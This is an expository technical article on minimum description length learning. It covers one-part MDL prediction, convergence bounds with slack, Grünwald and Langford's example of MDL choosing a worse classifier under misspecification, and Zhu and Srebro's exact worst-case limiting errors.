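A more radical form of MDL does not separate the model from the data. It describes the past by the shortest program whose output begins with it. For each possible next symbol, if the program must be k bits longer to output that symbol as well, the symbol's predicted probability is 2^(−k). Hutter (2003) analysed this predictor in *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity*.

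The guarantee carries over when a program can compute the sequence. The symbols that occur get a probability of 1 at all but at most *n* steps, where *n* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the whole sequence. The probability of symbols that do not occur converges to 0, but for a sequence with a 500-bit program, Hutter's bound would allow a wrong symbol to also get a probability of 1 for 2^500 steps. A follow-up, *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, found that this convergence can indeed be slow.

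The predictor fails on random data. Programs have whole numbers of bits, so the only probabilities available are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If a coin lands heads with probability 3/8, every prediction for heads is off by at least 1/8, however long the sequence. Rescaling the predictions to add up to 1 allows other values, such as 1/3 and 2/3, but if the probability of heads is 5/12, every prediction is still off by at least 1/12. These errors can also affect decisions. Hutter constructs a case with three or more possible actions in which the expected loss exceeds the best achievable loss by a constant factor at every step.

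This problem does not show up in the total code length. On every typical sequence from a computable source, the one-part length stays within a constant number of bits of the length under Solomonoff's universal mixture, which averages over all programs and predicts very well. But a prediction depends on the difference between two successive lengths, and one extra bit in that difference can lower a probability from 1/2 to 1/4. Two-part MDL avoids the problem because it uses code lengths only to choose a model, which then supplies the probabilities.

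### Guarantees for single sequences

The largest list in the theory contains every model ν whose probabilities a program can compute, and |ν| is the length of the shortest program that does so. The true source then only has to be computable to be on the list.

Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, studied this list with λ = 3. The total expected squared error is finite, with a bound of order |μ|·2^(1.5|μ|), where μ is the true model. This bound is larger than Poland and Hutter's for λ = 1. But the total squared error is also finite along every sequence that is Martin-Löf random with respect to μ, meaning it passes every statistical test that a program could apply against the true source.

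A sequence is random in this sense with probability 1, but a guarantee that holds with probability 1 can still fail on particular random sequences. Hutter and Muchnik proved in *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* (2007) that the guarantee does fail for some universal mixtures. Their example uses the binary digits of Chaitin's number, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. No program can distinguish these digits from fair coin tosses. A universal mixture may give most of its weight to a component that draws a number uniformly from those below Chaitin's number. Wherever the next digit is 0, this component predicts 0 with certainty, although the right probability is one half.

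That component is not a proper computable distribution, so it is not on Milovanov's list. The heavier penalty also ensures that only finitely many models can ever be selected on a given random sequence. Models for which the sequence is not random eventually stop being selected, and by a theorem of Vovk the predictions of the others converge to those of the true distribution. The bound is large because up to about 2^(1.5|μ|) models might be selected at some point, but Milovanov knows of no sequence on which that many are.

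### When the learner only comes close to the minimum

No algorithm can find the exact minimum over all computable models, and on smaller lists the search is often too expensive. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, therefore let the learner use any model whose score is within C bits of the lowest, for a fixed C. For every λ of 1 or more, they prove that the total expected squared error is at most

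16 · 21 · λ · 2^(C/λ) / w

where 21 is Poland and Hutter's constant.

The argument is shortest at λ = 2. Let μ be the true model and let R be the ratio ν(past)/μ(past) for some other model ν. The learner may use ν only while R is at least 2^(−C)·(w/w_ν)², where w_ν is the prior weight of ν. The square root of R starts at 1. At each step its expected value falls by the fraction 1 − A, where A is the affinity between the two models' predictions for the next symbol. Since the root cannot become negative, these expected falls add up to at most 1. The squared error of a prediction is at most 8(1 − A), so the errors that ν makes while R is at least c total no more than 8/√c. Putting in the threshold gives 8·2^(C/2)·w_ν/w, and summing over all models gives

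8 · 2^(C/2) / w

For a 20-bit true model, that is 8.4 million with no slack and 268 million with 10 bits of slack. The same steps work for other values of λ above 1, with the power 1/λ, but the constant grows without limit as λ approaches 1, just as it does for independent data. At λ = 1, Li and colleagues rely on Poland and Hutter's bound instead.

At λ = 1, each extra bit of slack doubles the bound. A heavier penalty reduces the effect of slack, but increasing λ only helps until it reaches about 0.7·C, where λ·2^(C/λ) is smallest. Li and colleagues also construct lists on which a permitted choice of models produces a total of this order, so the worst-case total does depend on C. With C = 0 and λ = 3, their bound on the expected total is about 1,000/w, which improves on Milovanov's.

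The guarantee fails on the list of all computable models when λ is below 1. Suppose the source is a fair coin and the learner has seen 1,000 tosses. The true model's score is 1,000 bits plus a small constant. Another model stores the 1,000 tosses and continues with some fixed sequence. Its description takes about 1,020 bits, including the bits that mark where the stored string ends, and the tosses then take no additional bits to encode. At λ = 0.9 its score is about 920, which is lower than the true model's. Li and colleagues prove that after any past sequence, some model of this kind is within a constant number of bits of the lowest score. A learner that always chooses such a model predicts every toss with certainty, so its squared error is 1/2 at every step and its total error is infinite.

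Their inequalities also imply that the exact minimizer has in effect stored the past. For any λ below 1, it gives the whole past a probability above some fixed positive number, however long the past is, while the fair coin's probability for it halves with each toss. Storing the past need not spoil the predictions. A model that stores the 1,000 tosses and then predicts a fair coin takes about as many bits as one that stores them and then predicts zeros, and its next prediction is exactly right. The theorem shows that some permitted way of choosing models fails. It leaves open whether others succeed and what exact minimization does.

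The failure also depends on the prior. Multiplying every description length by λ is the same as running plain MDL with the weights raised to the power λ. Poland and Hutter's theorem still applies if those weights have a finite sum. With the code that uses 2 log n + 1 bits for model number n, the sum is finite for every λ above one half, but for the list of all computable models, it is infinite for every λ below 1.

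Li and colleagues also consider slack proportional to the score, where the learner may use any model within, for example, 1% of the minimum. On the list of all computable models, this can make the total error infinite for every λ. The lowest score for m fair tosses is about m bits, so the slack grows with the data and eventually exceeds any fixed difference in score between models. For λ below 1, it soon permits the models that store the past. For λ of 1 or more, the proof uses a model of a slightly biased coin. With 1% slack, a model in which the coin lands heads 52.9% of the time remains permitted at every late step with a probability of at least 84%. The total error is infinite, but the error at each step is only about 0.002.

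The learner may also choose much worse models. One such model tosses a fair coin m times and then produces heads forever. It fits the past as well as the true model does, and its description is longer only by the bits needed to state m, about 28 bits for m = 10,000. One percent of the score is 100 bits by then, so at λ = 1 the learner may use this model, and at the next step a similar one that switches to heads one toss later. Each model predicts heads with certainty, which gives a squared error of 1/2. The bits needed to state m grow only logarithmically, so the learner can make the same choice at any λ of 1 or more once m is large enough.

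The exact minimizer is also always permitted, and its total error is finite for λ of 1 or more. So whether a learner with proportional slack predicts well depends on which permitted models its search tends to find, and the score alone does not determine that. To keep the slack within a fixed number of bits, the percentage tolerance would have to shrink in proportion to 1/m.

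## How can it prefer a worse rule however much data it sees?

The guarantees so far require the learner's list to contain the true source or something very close to it. When it contains neither, plain MDL can keep choosing a worse rule however much data it sees. Grünwald and Langford constructed classification problems in which the best rule takes only a few bits to describe, but plain MDL almost certainly outputs a worse rule at every large sample size. In the example below, the best rule errs on 10% of cases and the learner's choice errs on 20%. The learner even does better with 100 cases than with 1,000.

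### Easy and hard cases

Each input is an infinite sequence of binary features x₀, x₁, x₂, and so on. Rule h_k predicts that the label equals feature x_k. The good rule is h₀, with risk μ, and every other rule has the same higher risk μ′. The source generates each case independently:

- A fair coin determines the label y.
- With probability 2μ′ the case is hard. Otherwise it is easy.
- On a hard case, each feature from x₁ onward comes from its own fair coin toss. On an easy case, all of these features equal y.
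- On any case, x₀ equals y with probability 1 − μ and differs from it otherwise.

The bad rules are therefore right on every easy case and make independent random predictions on the hard ones. A case is hard with probability 2μ′, and the bad rules get half of the hard cases wrong, so their risk is μ′. With μ = 0.1 and μ′ = 0.2, 40% of cases are hard.

Infinitely long inputs can represent fairly familiar things. The features could be the binary digits of a single real number, with each rule reading one digit, or the forecasts of stock pickers who all get the easy calls right and guess at random on the hard ones. The learner needs to examine only finitely many rules. Writing out the labels of m cases takes m bits, so it can ignore any rule whose name alone takes much more than that.

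The argument also requires the learner to have a heavy-tailed prior. The numbers below use a prior from Zhu and Srebro, which gives h₀ a weight of 0.1 and bad rule number k a weight of 1/(k log² k + 10). Naming h₀ then takes 3.3 bits, and naming bad rule k takes about log k + 2 log log k bits when k is large.

### One bit per hard case

If the sample contains n hard cases, a given bad rule fits all of them with probability 2^(−n), and it always fits the easy cases. The bad rules guess independently, so the learner can expect to find one that fits the whole sample among the first 2^n or so. Naming that rule takes about n bits, plus 2 log n for the second term of the code length, and there are no errors to list. Since n is close to 2μ′m, the total is about 2μ′m bits.

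The good rule's total is its 3.3 bits plus about m·H(μ) bits to list its errors. Both totals grow in proportion to the sample, so the bad rule has the smaller total for all large m whenever μ′ is below H(μ)/2. For μ = 0.1 this threshold is 0.234, and a bad rule with a risk of 0.2 is below it.

With 100 cases, about 40 are hard. Naming a bad rule that fits them takes 40 + 2 log 40, or about 51 bits. The good rule's total is 47 bits, the same as for the short rule with 10 errors in the earlier example, so the good rule has the shorter description in a typical sample of this size. But its total grows by about 0.47 bits per case and the bad rule's by only about 0.40, so beyond about 180 cases the bad rule typically has the shorter description.

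| Cases | Total for h₀ (bits) | Total for a bad rule that fits perfectly (bits) | Chance that a bad rule wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 51 | about 40% |
| 1,000 | 468 | 417 | about 93% |
| 10,000 | 4,687 | 4,024 | over 99.9% |

The totals are for typical samples, while the chances allow for random variation in the number of hard cases, in the good rule's errors and in how soon a bad rule that fits the data turns up. Given these chances, the learner's expected risk rises with more data, from about 0.14 at 100 cases to 0.19 at 1,000 and almost exactly 0.20 at 10,000.

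The bad rule's index is in effect a list of the labels on the hard cases. Each hard case halves the number of bad rules that still fit, so the index of the surviving rule grows by one bit, the same number of bits needed to write down the label. This is a reasonable way to store the labels, since it uses no bits for the easy cases and one bit for each hard one. The good rule's code is less efficient here because it has to locate errors among all the cases, which takes 0.47 bits per case. But the learner uses the index as a rule for predicting new cases, and it is useless for new hard ones.

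Allowing a bad rule an error or two does not shorten the total description. With 40 hard cases, bad rules with exactly one error are 40 times as common as bad rules with none, so the learner finds one earlier on the list and needs log 40, or 5.3, fewer bits to name it. But identifying the error among 100 cases takes 6.6 bits. The learner therefore tends to choose a rule with no training errors and estimates a noise rate of zero, although the rule is wrong on a fifth of new cases.

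### The theorem and its proof

The same list of rules serves for every choice of risks. Grünwald and Langford prove that for any heavy-tailed prior, any μ strictly between 0 and 1/2 and any μ′ from μ up to but not including H(μ)/2, there is a data source with the following property. The best rule has risk μ, and for all large m, plain MDL outputs a rule with risk exactly μ′ with probability at least

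1 − 3·exp(−2√m)

The 3 comes from three ways a sample can be unusual. The proof allows every proportion to deviate by up to ε = m^(−1/4) and sets k to 2√m times 2^((2μ′+ε)m), which is slightly more rules than the counting argument gives.

- The sample may contain more than (2μ′ + ε)m hard cases. By a standard tail bound, this has probability at most exp(−2mε²), which equals exp(−2√m).
- There may be no more hard cases than that, and still none of the first k bad rules may fit them all. With n hard cases the probability is (1 − 2^(−n))^k, which is at most exp(−k/2^n) and therefore at most exp(−2√m).
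- The good rule may be lucky, with a training error below μ − ε. This also has probability at most exp(−2√m).

If none of these happens, some bad rule fits perfectly and takes at most 2μ′m + m^(3/4) bits to name, plus smaller terms. The good rule h₀ needs at least about m·H(μ − ε) bits. The bad rule's total is therefore shorter by m·(H(μ) − 2μ′) bits, minus terms that grow like m^(3/4), and this difference is positive once m is large enough. The learner may output a different rule, but any rule that beats h₀ is also bad, with risk μ′.

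In the example, the condition that m be large means a sample of about 15 million cases. The advantage is only 0.069 bits per case, and the proof's allowances cancel it in smaller samples. At 15 million cases, the failure probability in the theorem is negligible. The table shows that the learner typically fails much sooner, so the 15 million figure reflects allowances chosen for a convenient proof more than the sample size at which the learner starts to fail.

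The construction first appeared in Grünwald and Langford's 2004 conference paper. In the 2007 journal version, they thank Hutter for finding an error in an earlier version of the theorem, but the statement about MDL is the same in both papers. The theorem also covers Bayesian prediction, with a smaller gap.

A single source and a single prior produce the failure at every large sample size m. This is harder to achieve than Zhang's example for well-specified problems, which needs a new list of candidates for each sample size. Grünwald and Langford note that at any given sample size, every non-trivial learner fails on some problem, so an example tailored to the sample size would be weak evidence against MDL in particular.

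### A winner that keeps changing

The learner keeps switching from one bad rule to another. Van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, describes the same behaviour for the Bayesian posterior, which keeps most of its weight on bad hypotheses forever while the favoured one changes. In the example, the current winner errs on about one new case in five. After 1,000 cases, a single error adds 10 bits to its total. The next rule on the list that fits every case so far usually takes only a bit or two more to name, so the learner switches to it. The new rule has fit the hard cases only by guessing correctly, and it too errs on the next one with probability one half.

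Endless switching between models was harmless in the sequential problems that Poland and Hutter studied, because the competing models' predictions converged. Here the bad rules' predictions continue to differ from one another on half of the hard cases, and each rule the learner switches to is as bad as the last.

This can continue forever only if there are infinitely many bad rules. With a finite list, the learner eventually recovers. Suppose there are 2^400 bad rules. Up to about 1,000 cases, at least one of them usually still fits perfectly. After that, even the best bad rule makes errors, which must be listed too, and the learner switches to the good rule at around 2,000 cases. Doubling the number of bad rules delays the switch by only about five cases, so the list has to be astronomically long to cause trouble in a large sample. Lists that long are easy to find. For example, there are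 2^400 different 400-bit programs, though they may not behave like independent guessers.

### How large the gap can be

The excess risk in this construction can come arbitrarily close to H(μ)/2 − μ, which is positive for every μ strictly between 0 and 1/2. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − μ)/μ = 4, so the maximum is at μ = 0.2, where H(μ)/2 is 0.361 and the gap is 0.161. (At this point the paper misprints H(μ) for H(μ)/2.) A learner could end up with an error of about 36% when a rule with 20% error was available.

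The relative loss is greater when the good rule is more accurate. At μ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.040, so the learner's risk can be four times that of the best rule. The construction only shows that errors of this size are possible, and Zhu and Srebro later found that the exact worst case is somewhat higher.

A better prior over the rules would not have prevented the failure. The argument works for any positive weight on h₀, even one very close to 1, because the weight contributes only a fixed number of bits, which becomes negligible as the totals grow with the sample. Grünwald and Langford also consider a correct prior. They pick a rule at random according to the prior weights, make it the good rule, and make h₀ a bad one, so each rule's prior weight equals its probability of being the best. The learner still fails whichever rule they pick, with an excess risk of 0.15 when μ = 0.2 and μ′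 = 0.35. A learner that uses the same prior but weighs description length more heavily finds the best rule.

They attribute the failure to the way rules are turned into probability distributions. A prior over rules expresses beliefs only about which rule is best, but the score also assumes a constant noise rate, which is false in this problem.

### Why the convergence theorem does not apply

Barron and Cover's theorem does not apply to this problem, because no rule combined with a constant noise rate describes the source. The bad rules are wrong on half of the hard cases and on none of the easy ones. The good rule is wrong equally often on easy and hard cases, but on easy cases the other features reveal its errors. If x₁, x₂ and all the rest agree with one another and x₀ disagrees with them, x₀ is certainly wrong.

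Constant noise would have protected the learner. Suppose the labels were the predictions of h₀, flipped with probability μ independently of all the features, and each bad rule disagreed with h₀ on a random fraction d of inputs. To fit the sample, a bad rule would have to disagree with h₀ on exactly the flipped cases. The chance of this is about d^(μm)·(1 − d)^((1−μ)m), and naming the first rule that manages it takes about

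m·(H(μ) + KL(μ‖d))

bits. This is never less than m·H(μ), the cost of listing the good rule's errors. At d = μ the two are equal to leading order, and the smaller terms decide in favour of the good rule. So when noise is truly random, luck costs at least as much as an honest list of errors. In the counterexample, the bad rules need luck on only 40% of the cases, which costs 0.40 bits per case against 0.47.

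The good rule has the lowest KL divergence from the truth as well as the lowest error rate, so the failure is not just a mismatch between scoring by code length and scoring by error rate. Grünwald and Langford show that when each rule's noise rate is set to its risk, its divergence is H(risk) minus a constant that is the same for all rules. In the example, the good rule's divergence is 0.28 bits per case. The learner actually outputs a rule that errs on one case in five, paired with a noise rate of zero, so the divergence of its output is infinite.

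When the model is wrong, it also takes more data for each inferior candidate to show a worse fit. Van Ommen illustrates this with two candidate coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8. If the real coin's probability is 0.6, the second candidate is the better approximation, but the first still fits at least as well in about 10% of samples of 50 tosses. If the real probability were 0.8, this would happen in less than one sample in ten thousand. More data is enough to solve the problem when there are two candidates, but when there are infinitely many, some inferior ones always happen to fit better.

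Grünwald (2007), in *It's MDL Jim, but not as we know it*, a post on Langford's blog, also draws the line at whether the model contains the truth. If it doesn't, both MDL and Bayesian inference may fail to find a good approximation that the model does contain. Grünwald and Langford get inconsistency even when they make the divergence between the truth and the best pair as small as they like. In their problems, however, the excess risk shrinks with that divergence, so it is small when the model is nearly correct.

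### Two ways for the model to be wrong

A rule paired with a noise rate can be wrong because the rule is not the best possible one, or because its errors are not spread evenly over the inputs. Grünwald and Langford give a version of the problem for each case.

The list in the construction above does not contain the best possible rule, which is to follow x₁, x₂ and the rest whenever they agree, and x₀ otherwise. That rule errs only when the case is hard and x₀ is wrong, which happens in 4% of cases, while the best rule on the list errs in 10%. This misspecification is easy to miss, because an analyst who recorded only x₀ and the label would find that x₀ is wrong 10% of the time whatever its value, as the model assumes. The model is wrong only in what it implies about the other features.

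The other version changes only x₀. On an easy case, x₀ always equals the label. On a hard case, it is wrong with probability μ/(2μ′), which is 0.25 in the example. The risk of h₀ is still 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, but h₀ is now the best possible rule, on or off the list. It makes no errors on easy cases, and no other feature gives any information about the label on hard ones. The model is wrong only in assuming a constant noise rate, since the true rate is 0 on easy cases and 25% on hard ones. The spam filter example had the same problem, because the filter was always right on most of the mail and often wrong on the rest.

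The same proof works for this version, because it uses only the overall error rate of h₀ and the fact that the bad rules guess. So a learner can have the best possible rule on its list, with a 3.3-bit name, and still reject it at every large sample size because the learner makes a false assumption about where the errors fall.

If hard cases had their own noise rate, listing the errors of h₀ would take 0.4·H(0.25), or 0.325 bits per case, instead of the 0.469 bits needed under the assumed constant rate. At 1,000 cases, the good rule would then need about 328 bits and the bad one 417, so the learner would choose the good rule.

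Some MDL methods use several noise rates. Grünwald and Langford point out that Quinlan and Rivest, and later Wallace and Patrick, encoded the errors of a decision tree separately for each leaf, where a leaf is a region of inputs that receive the same prediction. Trees of unlimited depth with a rate for each leaf can approximate almost any relationship between inputs and labels, so the counterexample doesn't apply to them. But they form a much larger set of hypotheses, and a learner may need far more data to find a good one. A constant rate is a common default because the designer rarely knows which inputs are hard.

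### Smaller lists and larger ones

Convergence is possible under misspecification, but the existing theorems apply only when the model is simple or closed under mixing, and the list in the counterexample is neither.

A list is simple enough if its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible labelling, is finite. The training errors of all the rules then approach their risks together as the sample grows, so eventually no bad rule has a training error far below its risk. In the counterexample the VC dimension is infinite, and at every sample size some bad rule with a 20% risk has a training error of zero.

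A model is convex, or closed under mixing, if every weighted average of its distributions also belongs to it. Li (1997) proved that two-part MDL is consistent in KL divergence for such models, even when they don't contain the true distribution. This suggests adding all the mixtures to the model as a fix. Van Ommen notes that filling in the gaps between hypotheses is not enough in general. Adding all the coins in between solves the problem in the two-coin example, but the same problem occurs in regression with many variables, where the parameters already form a continuous range.

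Adding the mixtures can also lead to a worse classifier. Grünwald and Langford give an example with three rules, each of which again reads one feature. In each case, one rule chosen at random is right, and the other two both copy the result of a single fair coin toss. Each rule is certain to be right a third of the time and is right half of the time otherwise, so its risk is 1/3.

Among all mixtures of the three rules, the distribution closest to the truth gives each rule a weight of 1/3 and a noise rate of zero. It needs 0.79 bits per case, while any single rule needs at least 0.92. But predicting a label from this mixture means taking a majority vote. The two rules that share a coin always outvote the one that is right, so the vote is wrong whenever the coin is wrong. This happens half of the time, so the vote is no better than chance. A learner that converged to this mixture would encode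 the labels in the fewest bits but predict them worse than any of the three rules alone.

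## How large is the remaining error for a fixed penalty weight?

Grünwald and Langford's construction shows that plain MDL can end up with a risk of almost H(L*)/2, where L* is the risk of the best rule. Another source or another prior might do more damage, and the construction covers only λ = 1. Zhu and Srebro found the exact answer for every fixed penalty weight. They take the worst limiting error over all data sources and all priors, provided that the best rule has a prior weight of at least 0.1. (Any other fixed minimum gives the same limits, because a fixed number of bits becomes negligible per case.)

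For λ up to 1, the worst limiting error is

1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ)

For λ above 1, it is the number q between 0 and 1/2 that solves U(q) = H(L*), where

U(q) = −(λ − 1)·log(q^a + (1 − q)^a), with a = λ/(λ − 1)

This form of U is simpler than the published one, and a derivation follows. The table gives the worst limiting error for several penalty weights and values of L*.

| λ | L* = 0.01 | L* = 0.1 | L* = 0.2 | L* = 0.4 |
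|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.429 | 0.961 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.106 | 0.478 | 0.632 | 0.740 |
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.278 | 0.394 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.166 | 0.269 | 0.429 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.110 | 0.212 | 0.405 |

Every entry exceeds the L* at the top of its column, so no fixed λ makes the learner consistent on all problems. A heavier penalty still helps. When L* is 0.1 and λ is large, the excess risk is about 0.1/λ, so multiplying λ by ten cuts the excess risk to roughly a tenth. These values are worst cases, and the learner will do better on many sources.

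### Why the error cannot be larger

A counting argument explains the entry 0.278 for λ = 1 and L* = 0.1. Suppose the learner outputs a rule with no training errors. Its total description is no longer than the best rule's, which is about 0.469 bits per case, so its name takes at most about 0.469 bits per case. At most about 2^(0.469m) rules have names that short. A rule with risk q gets all m cases right with probability (1 − q)^m. If q is above 0.278, this probability shrinks faster than the number of rules grows, so in a large sample almost certainly no rule with risk above 0.278 has both a perfect record and a short enough name.

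The full proof must also cover rules that make some training errors. It starts from a version of the Occam bound, which limits how far a rule's training error can differ from its risk, given the length of its description. By the KL divergence bound, the training error L_S(h) of a fixed rule h equals any particular value k/m with probability at most 2^(−m·KL(k/m‖L(h))). There are m + 1 possible values, so KL(L_S(h)‖L(h)) is at least t with probability at most (m + 1)·2^(−mt).

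Now choose t separately for each rule so that this probability equals 2^(−|h|)·δ/2, where δ is a small number. Rules with long names get a larger t. By Kraft's inequality, the probabilities add up to at most δ/2 over the whole list. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, every rule on the list therefore satisfies

KL(L_S(h)‖L(h)) ≤ (|h| + log(2(m + 1)/δ))/m

For example, suppose a rule with a 60-bit name makes no errors on 1,000 cases. With δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.074 bits, so the rule's risk is at most about 5%. A rule with a 400-bit name that also makes no errors on these cases could have a risk of 25%.

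Let ĥ be the learner's output. Applying the bound to ĥ, multiplying by λ and adding H(L_S(ĥ)) to both sides gives

λ·KL(L_S(ĥ)‖L(ĥ)) + H(L_S(ĥ)) ≤ λ|ĥ|/m + H(L_S(ĥ)) + λ·log(2(m + 1)/δ)/m

The first two terms on the right are the learner's score per example. Because ĥ has the lowest score on the list, putting h* in its place can only increase them, apart from a difference of order (log m)/m between the entropy and the exact count of bits. The right-hand side then becomes λ|h*|/m + H(L_S(h*)) plus terms that vanish. The name of h* has a fixed length, so its cost per example vanishes too. Its training error converges to L*, because h* is a single rule that does not depend on the sample. For large m, this leaves

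λ·KL(L_S(ĥ)‖L(ĥ)) + H(L_S(ĥ)) ≤ H(L*) + a vanishing amount

The training error of ĥ is still unknown, except that the learner only accepts rules with a training error of at most 1/2. Zhu and Srebro therefore replace it with whichever value p makes the left-hand side smallest. If q is the risk of ĥ, then

min over p from 0 to 1/2 of { λ·KL(p‖q) + H(p) } ≤ H(L*) + a vanishing amount

The limiting error cannot exceed the largest q that satisfies this inequality.

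### Solving for the worst case

Writing out the KL divergence turns the expression in braces into

(1 − λ)·H(p) − λ·[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

The part in square brackets is linear in p and entropy is concave, so the sign of 1 − λ determines whether the whole curve bends down or up.

For λ up to 1 the curve is concave or straight, and its lowest point is at one of the two ends. At p = 1/2 its value is at least 1, because H(1/2) = 1 and the KL divergence cannot be negative. H(L*) is below 1, so that end cannot satisfy the inequality in a large sample. At p = 0 the value is λ·log(1/(1 − q)). Requiring this to be at most H(L*) gives

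q ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ)

Zhu and Srebro spell out this step only for q up to 1/2. The concavity argument also holds for larger q, which is needed when λ is below 1.

For λ above 1 the curve is convex, and its lowest point is in the interior. Let a = λ/(λ − 1), Z = q^a + (1 − q)^a and r = q^a/Z. Since λ = (λ − 1)·a, the expression is equal to

(λ − 1)·[KL(p‖r) − log Z]

The KL divergence is zero at p = r and positive everywhere else, so the minimum is −(λ − 1)·log Z, which is the formula for U(q) above. If q > 1/2, then r > 1/2, so the minimum over the permitted values of p is at p = 1/2. The value there is again at least 1, so the limiting error must be below 1/2.

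The published formula is U(q) = λ·KL(r‖q) + H(r), with r = 1/(1 + ((1 − q)/q)^a). Dividing the numerator and denominator of q^a/Z by q^a gives this same r. The published and short formulas also agree numerically at λ = 2 and q = 0.1665, where a = 2. The short formula gives −log(0.0277 + 0.6947) = 0.469. In the published formula, r is 0.038, the KL divergence is 0.117 and the entropy is 0.235, so the total is 2 × 0.117 + 0.235 = 0.469. Both results match the expected value, H(0.1).

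As λ falls towards 1, the exponent a grows without limit and q^a becomes negligible compared with (1 − q)^a. U(q) then approaches −log(1 − q), which is the other formula at λ = 1, so the worst limiting error changes continuously there.

Zhu and Srebro also bound the error at each sample size. For λ up to 1, the learner's expected risk exceeds the worst limiting error by at most a constant times

|h*|/m + (1/λ)·√(log³m/m)

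The constant is the same for all sources and priors, so the guarantee is uniform. The guarantee takes effect slowly, because the square root is still 0.089 at a million cases and 0.005 at a billion. The bound for λ above 1 has a similar form, with a description-length term proportional to λ and an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2L*)², which is large only when the best rule is close to chance.

### A source that reaches the bound

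Zhu and Srebro show that their bound is exact by constructing sources that come arbitrarily close to it. The inputs, rules and prior are the same as in the earlier example, but there are no easy or hard cases. Bit x₀ differs from the label with probability L*, and every later bit differs from the label with probability L′, independently of the other bits. The good rule h₀ therefore has risk L*, and every other rule has risk L′.

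For λ up to 1, the learner fails by choosing a bad rule with no training errors. A given bad rule fits all m cases with probability (1 − L′)^m, so the first one that does so is typically at around position (1 − L′)^(−m) on the list. Naming it takes about m·log(1/(1 − L′)) bits. The good rule needs about m·H(L*) bits to list its errors, so for large m the bad rule has the lower score whenever

λ·log(1/(1 − L′)) < H(L*)

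This is the same as L′ < 1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ).

Suppose λ = 1, L* = 0.1 and L′ = 0.25. A bad rule that fits the data then adds 0.415 bits per case to the description length, while the good rule adds 0.469. At 100 cases the learner typically picks the good rule, which totals 47 bits against 52 for the bad one. The bad rules catch up at about 250 cases, and at 1,000 cases the totals are about 468 bits for the good rule and 432 for the bad one. From then on, the learner's risk stays at 0.25.

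The rigorous version follows the earlier proof but uses the first 2√m/(1 − L′)^m bad rules. The probability that none of them fits is again at most exp(−2√m). These probabilities have a finite sum over all sample sizes, so with probability 1 at least one of the rules fits at all but finitely many sample sizes.

When λ is above 1, the bad rule with the lowest score no longer fits the sample perfectly. Each bit of a rule's name adds λ to the score, while each bit spent listing its errors adds 1, so a shorter name can make up for a few errors. Take λ = 2, L* = 0.1 and L′ = 0.16. The name of a bad rule that fits perfectly takes 0.252 bits per case, which adds 0.503 to the score, more than the good rule's total of 0.469. But a bad rule that errs on 3.5% of the sample turns up much earlier on the list. Its name takes only 0.116 bits per case, which adds 0.233, and its list of errors adds 0.219,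 for a total of 0.452. At 10,000 cases, the good rule's score is about 4,690 and the bad rule's is about 4,550.

In general, the best of the first 2^(m·KL(p‖L′)) bad rules has a training error of about p. This step needs a lower bound on luck as well as an upper bound, because the construction relies on lucky rules actually turning up. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro supply both in *Tight Bounds on the Binomial CDF, and the Minimum of i.i.d Binomials* (2025). For a rule with a risk of at most 1/2, the logarithm of the probability that its training error is p or less differs from −m·KL(p‖L′) by at most 4 log(m + 1), which is about 53 bits at 10,000 cases. The best bad rule with training error p therefore has a score per case of about

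λ·KL(p‖L′) + H(p)

The minimum over p is U(L′), the same quantity as in the upper bound. U is increasing on [0, 1/2], so the learner selects a bad rule whenever L′ is below the solution q of U(q) = H(L*).

The upper and lower bounds coincide because the Occam bound is nearly exact for this source. Adding up the failure probabilities of many rules usually overestimates the overall probability of failure, because similar rules tend to fit the same samples by chance. Here, though, the bad rules err independently. The prior also gives them codewords about as short as any code allows, so the number of bits needed to specify a rule that fits by chance matches how unlikely that fit is.

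Each of these sources stays the same as the sample grows, so the worst per-problem limiting error is as large as the uniform one. This is not true of plain MDL on well-specified problems, but the model in this construction is far from well-specified. Infinitely many independent bits each match the label with probability 1 − L′, so if L′ is below 1/2, the majority of x₁, x₂, … always equals the label. The labels are therefore perfectly predictable, but no rule on the list takes a majority.

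### Why independent errors do more harm

At λ = 1, the exact worst-case limiting error is higher than Grünwald and Langford's H(L*)/2 for every L* strictly between 0 and 1/2. If the best rule errs on 10% of cases, their construction gives a limiting error of up to 0.234, while the exact worst case is 0.278. If it errs on 1%, the figures are 0.040 and 0.054. The largest possible excess risk is 0.196, reached when the best rule errs on about 17% of cases, compared with 0.161 under their construction. Grünwald and Langford gave no upper bound for MDL, only a bound of H(L*) on the average error of a related Bayesian predictor.

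The difference comes from where the bad rules make their errors. In the earlier construction, they all guess on the same hard cases and are always right on the others. On each hard case, a rule makes half an error on average and needs one bit of luck to be right, which is 2 bits per expected error. If a rule instead has a small probability ε of erring on each case, it needs only about 1.44ε bits of luck to get a case right, or about 1.44 bits per expected error. When less luck is needed, the lucky rule has a shorter name, so rules with a higher risk can still beat the good one.

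Their proof contains a parameter that connects the two constructions. Let s be the error rate of the bad rules on hard cases. For the overall risk to be L′, a fraction L′/s of cases must be hard, and fitting all of them requires

(L′/s)·log(1/(1 − s))

bits per case. For L′ = 0.2 this is 0.400 bits at s = 0.5, 0.343 at s = 0.3 and 0.322 at s = 0.2, when every case is hard. The cost falls as the errors spread out, and it is lowest when they are spread evenly over all the inputs.

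Grünwald and Langford restricted s to values of at least 1/2. Their theorem also covers Bayesian prediction, in which the rules vote, and a vote among many independent rules that are each right more than half the time is almost always right. A learner that picks a single rule does not benefit from the independence of the other rules' errors.

### Better than chance, or not

Zhu and Srebro describe these results with terms from Mallinar and colleagues (2022). Overfitting is benign if the limiting error is still L*, tempered if the limiting error is higher but better than chance, and catastrophic if it can be as bad as chance or worse. In the worst case over sources and priors, overfitting is not benign at any fixed λ when L* is strictly between 0 and 1/2.

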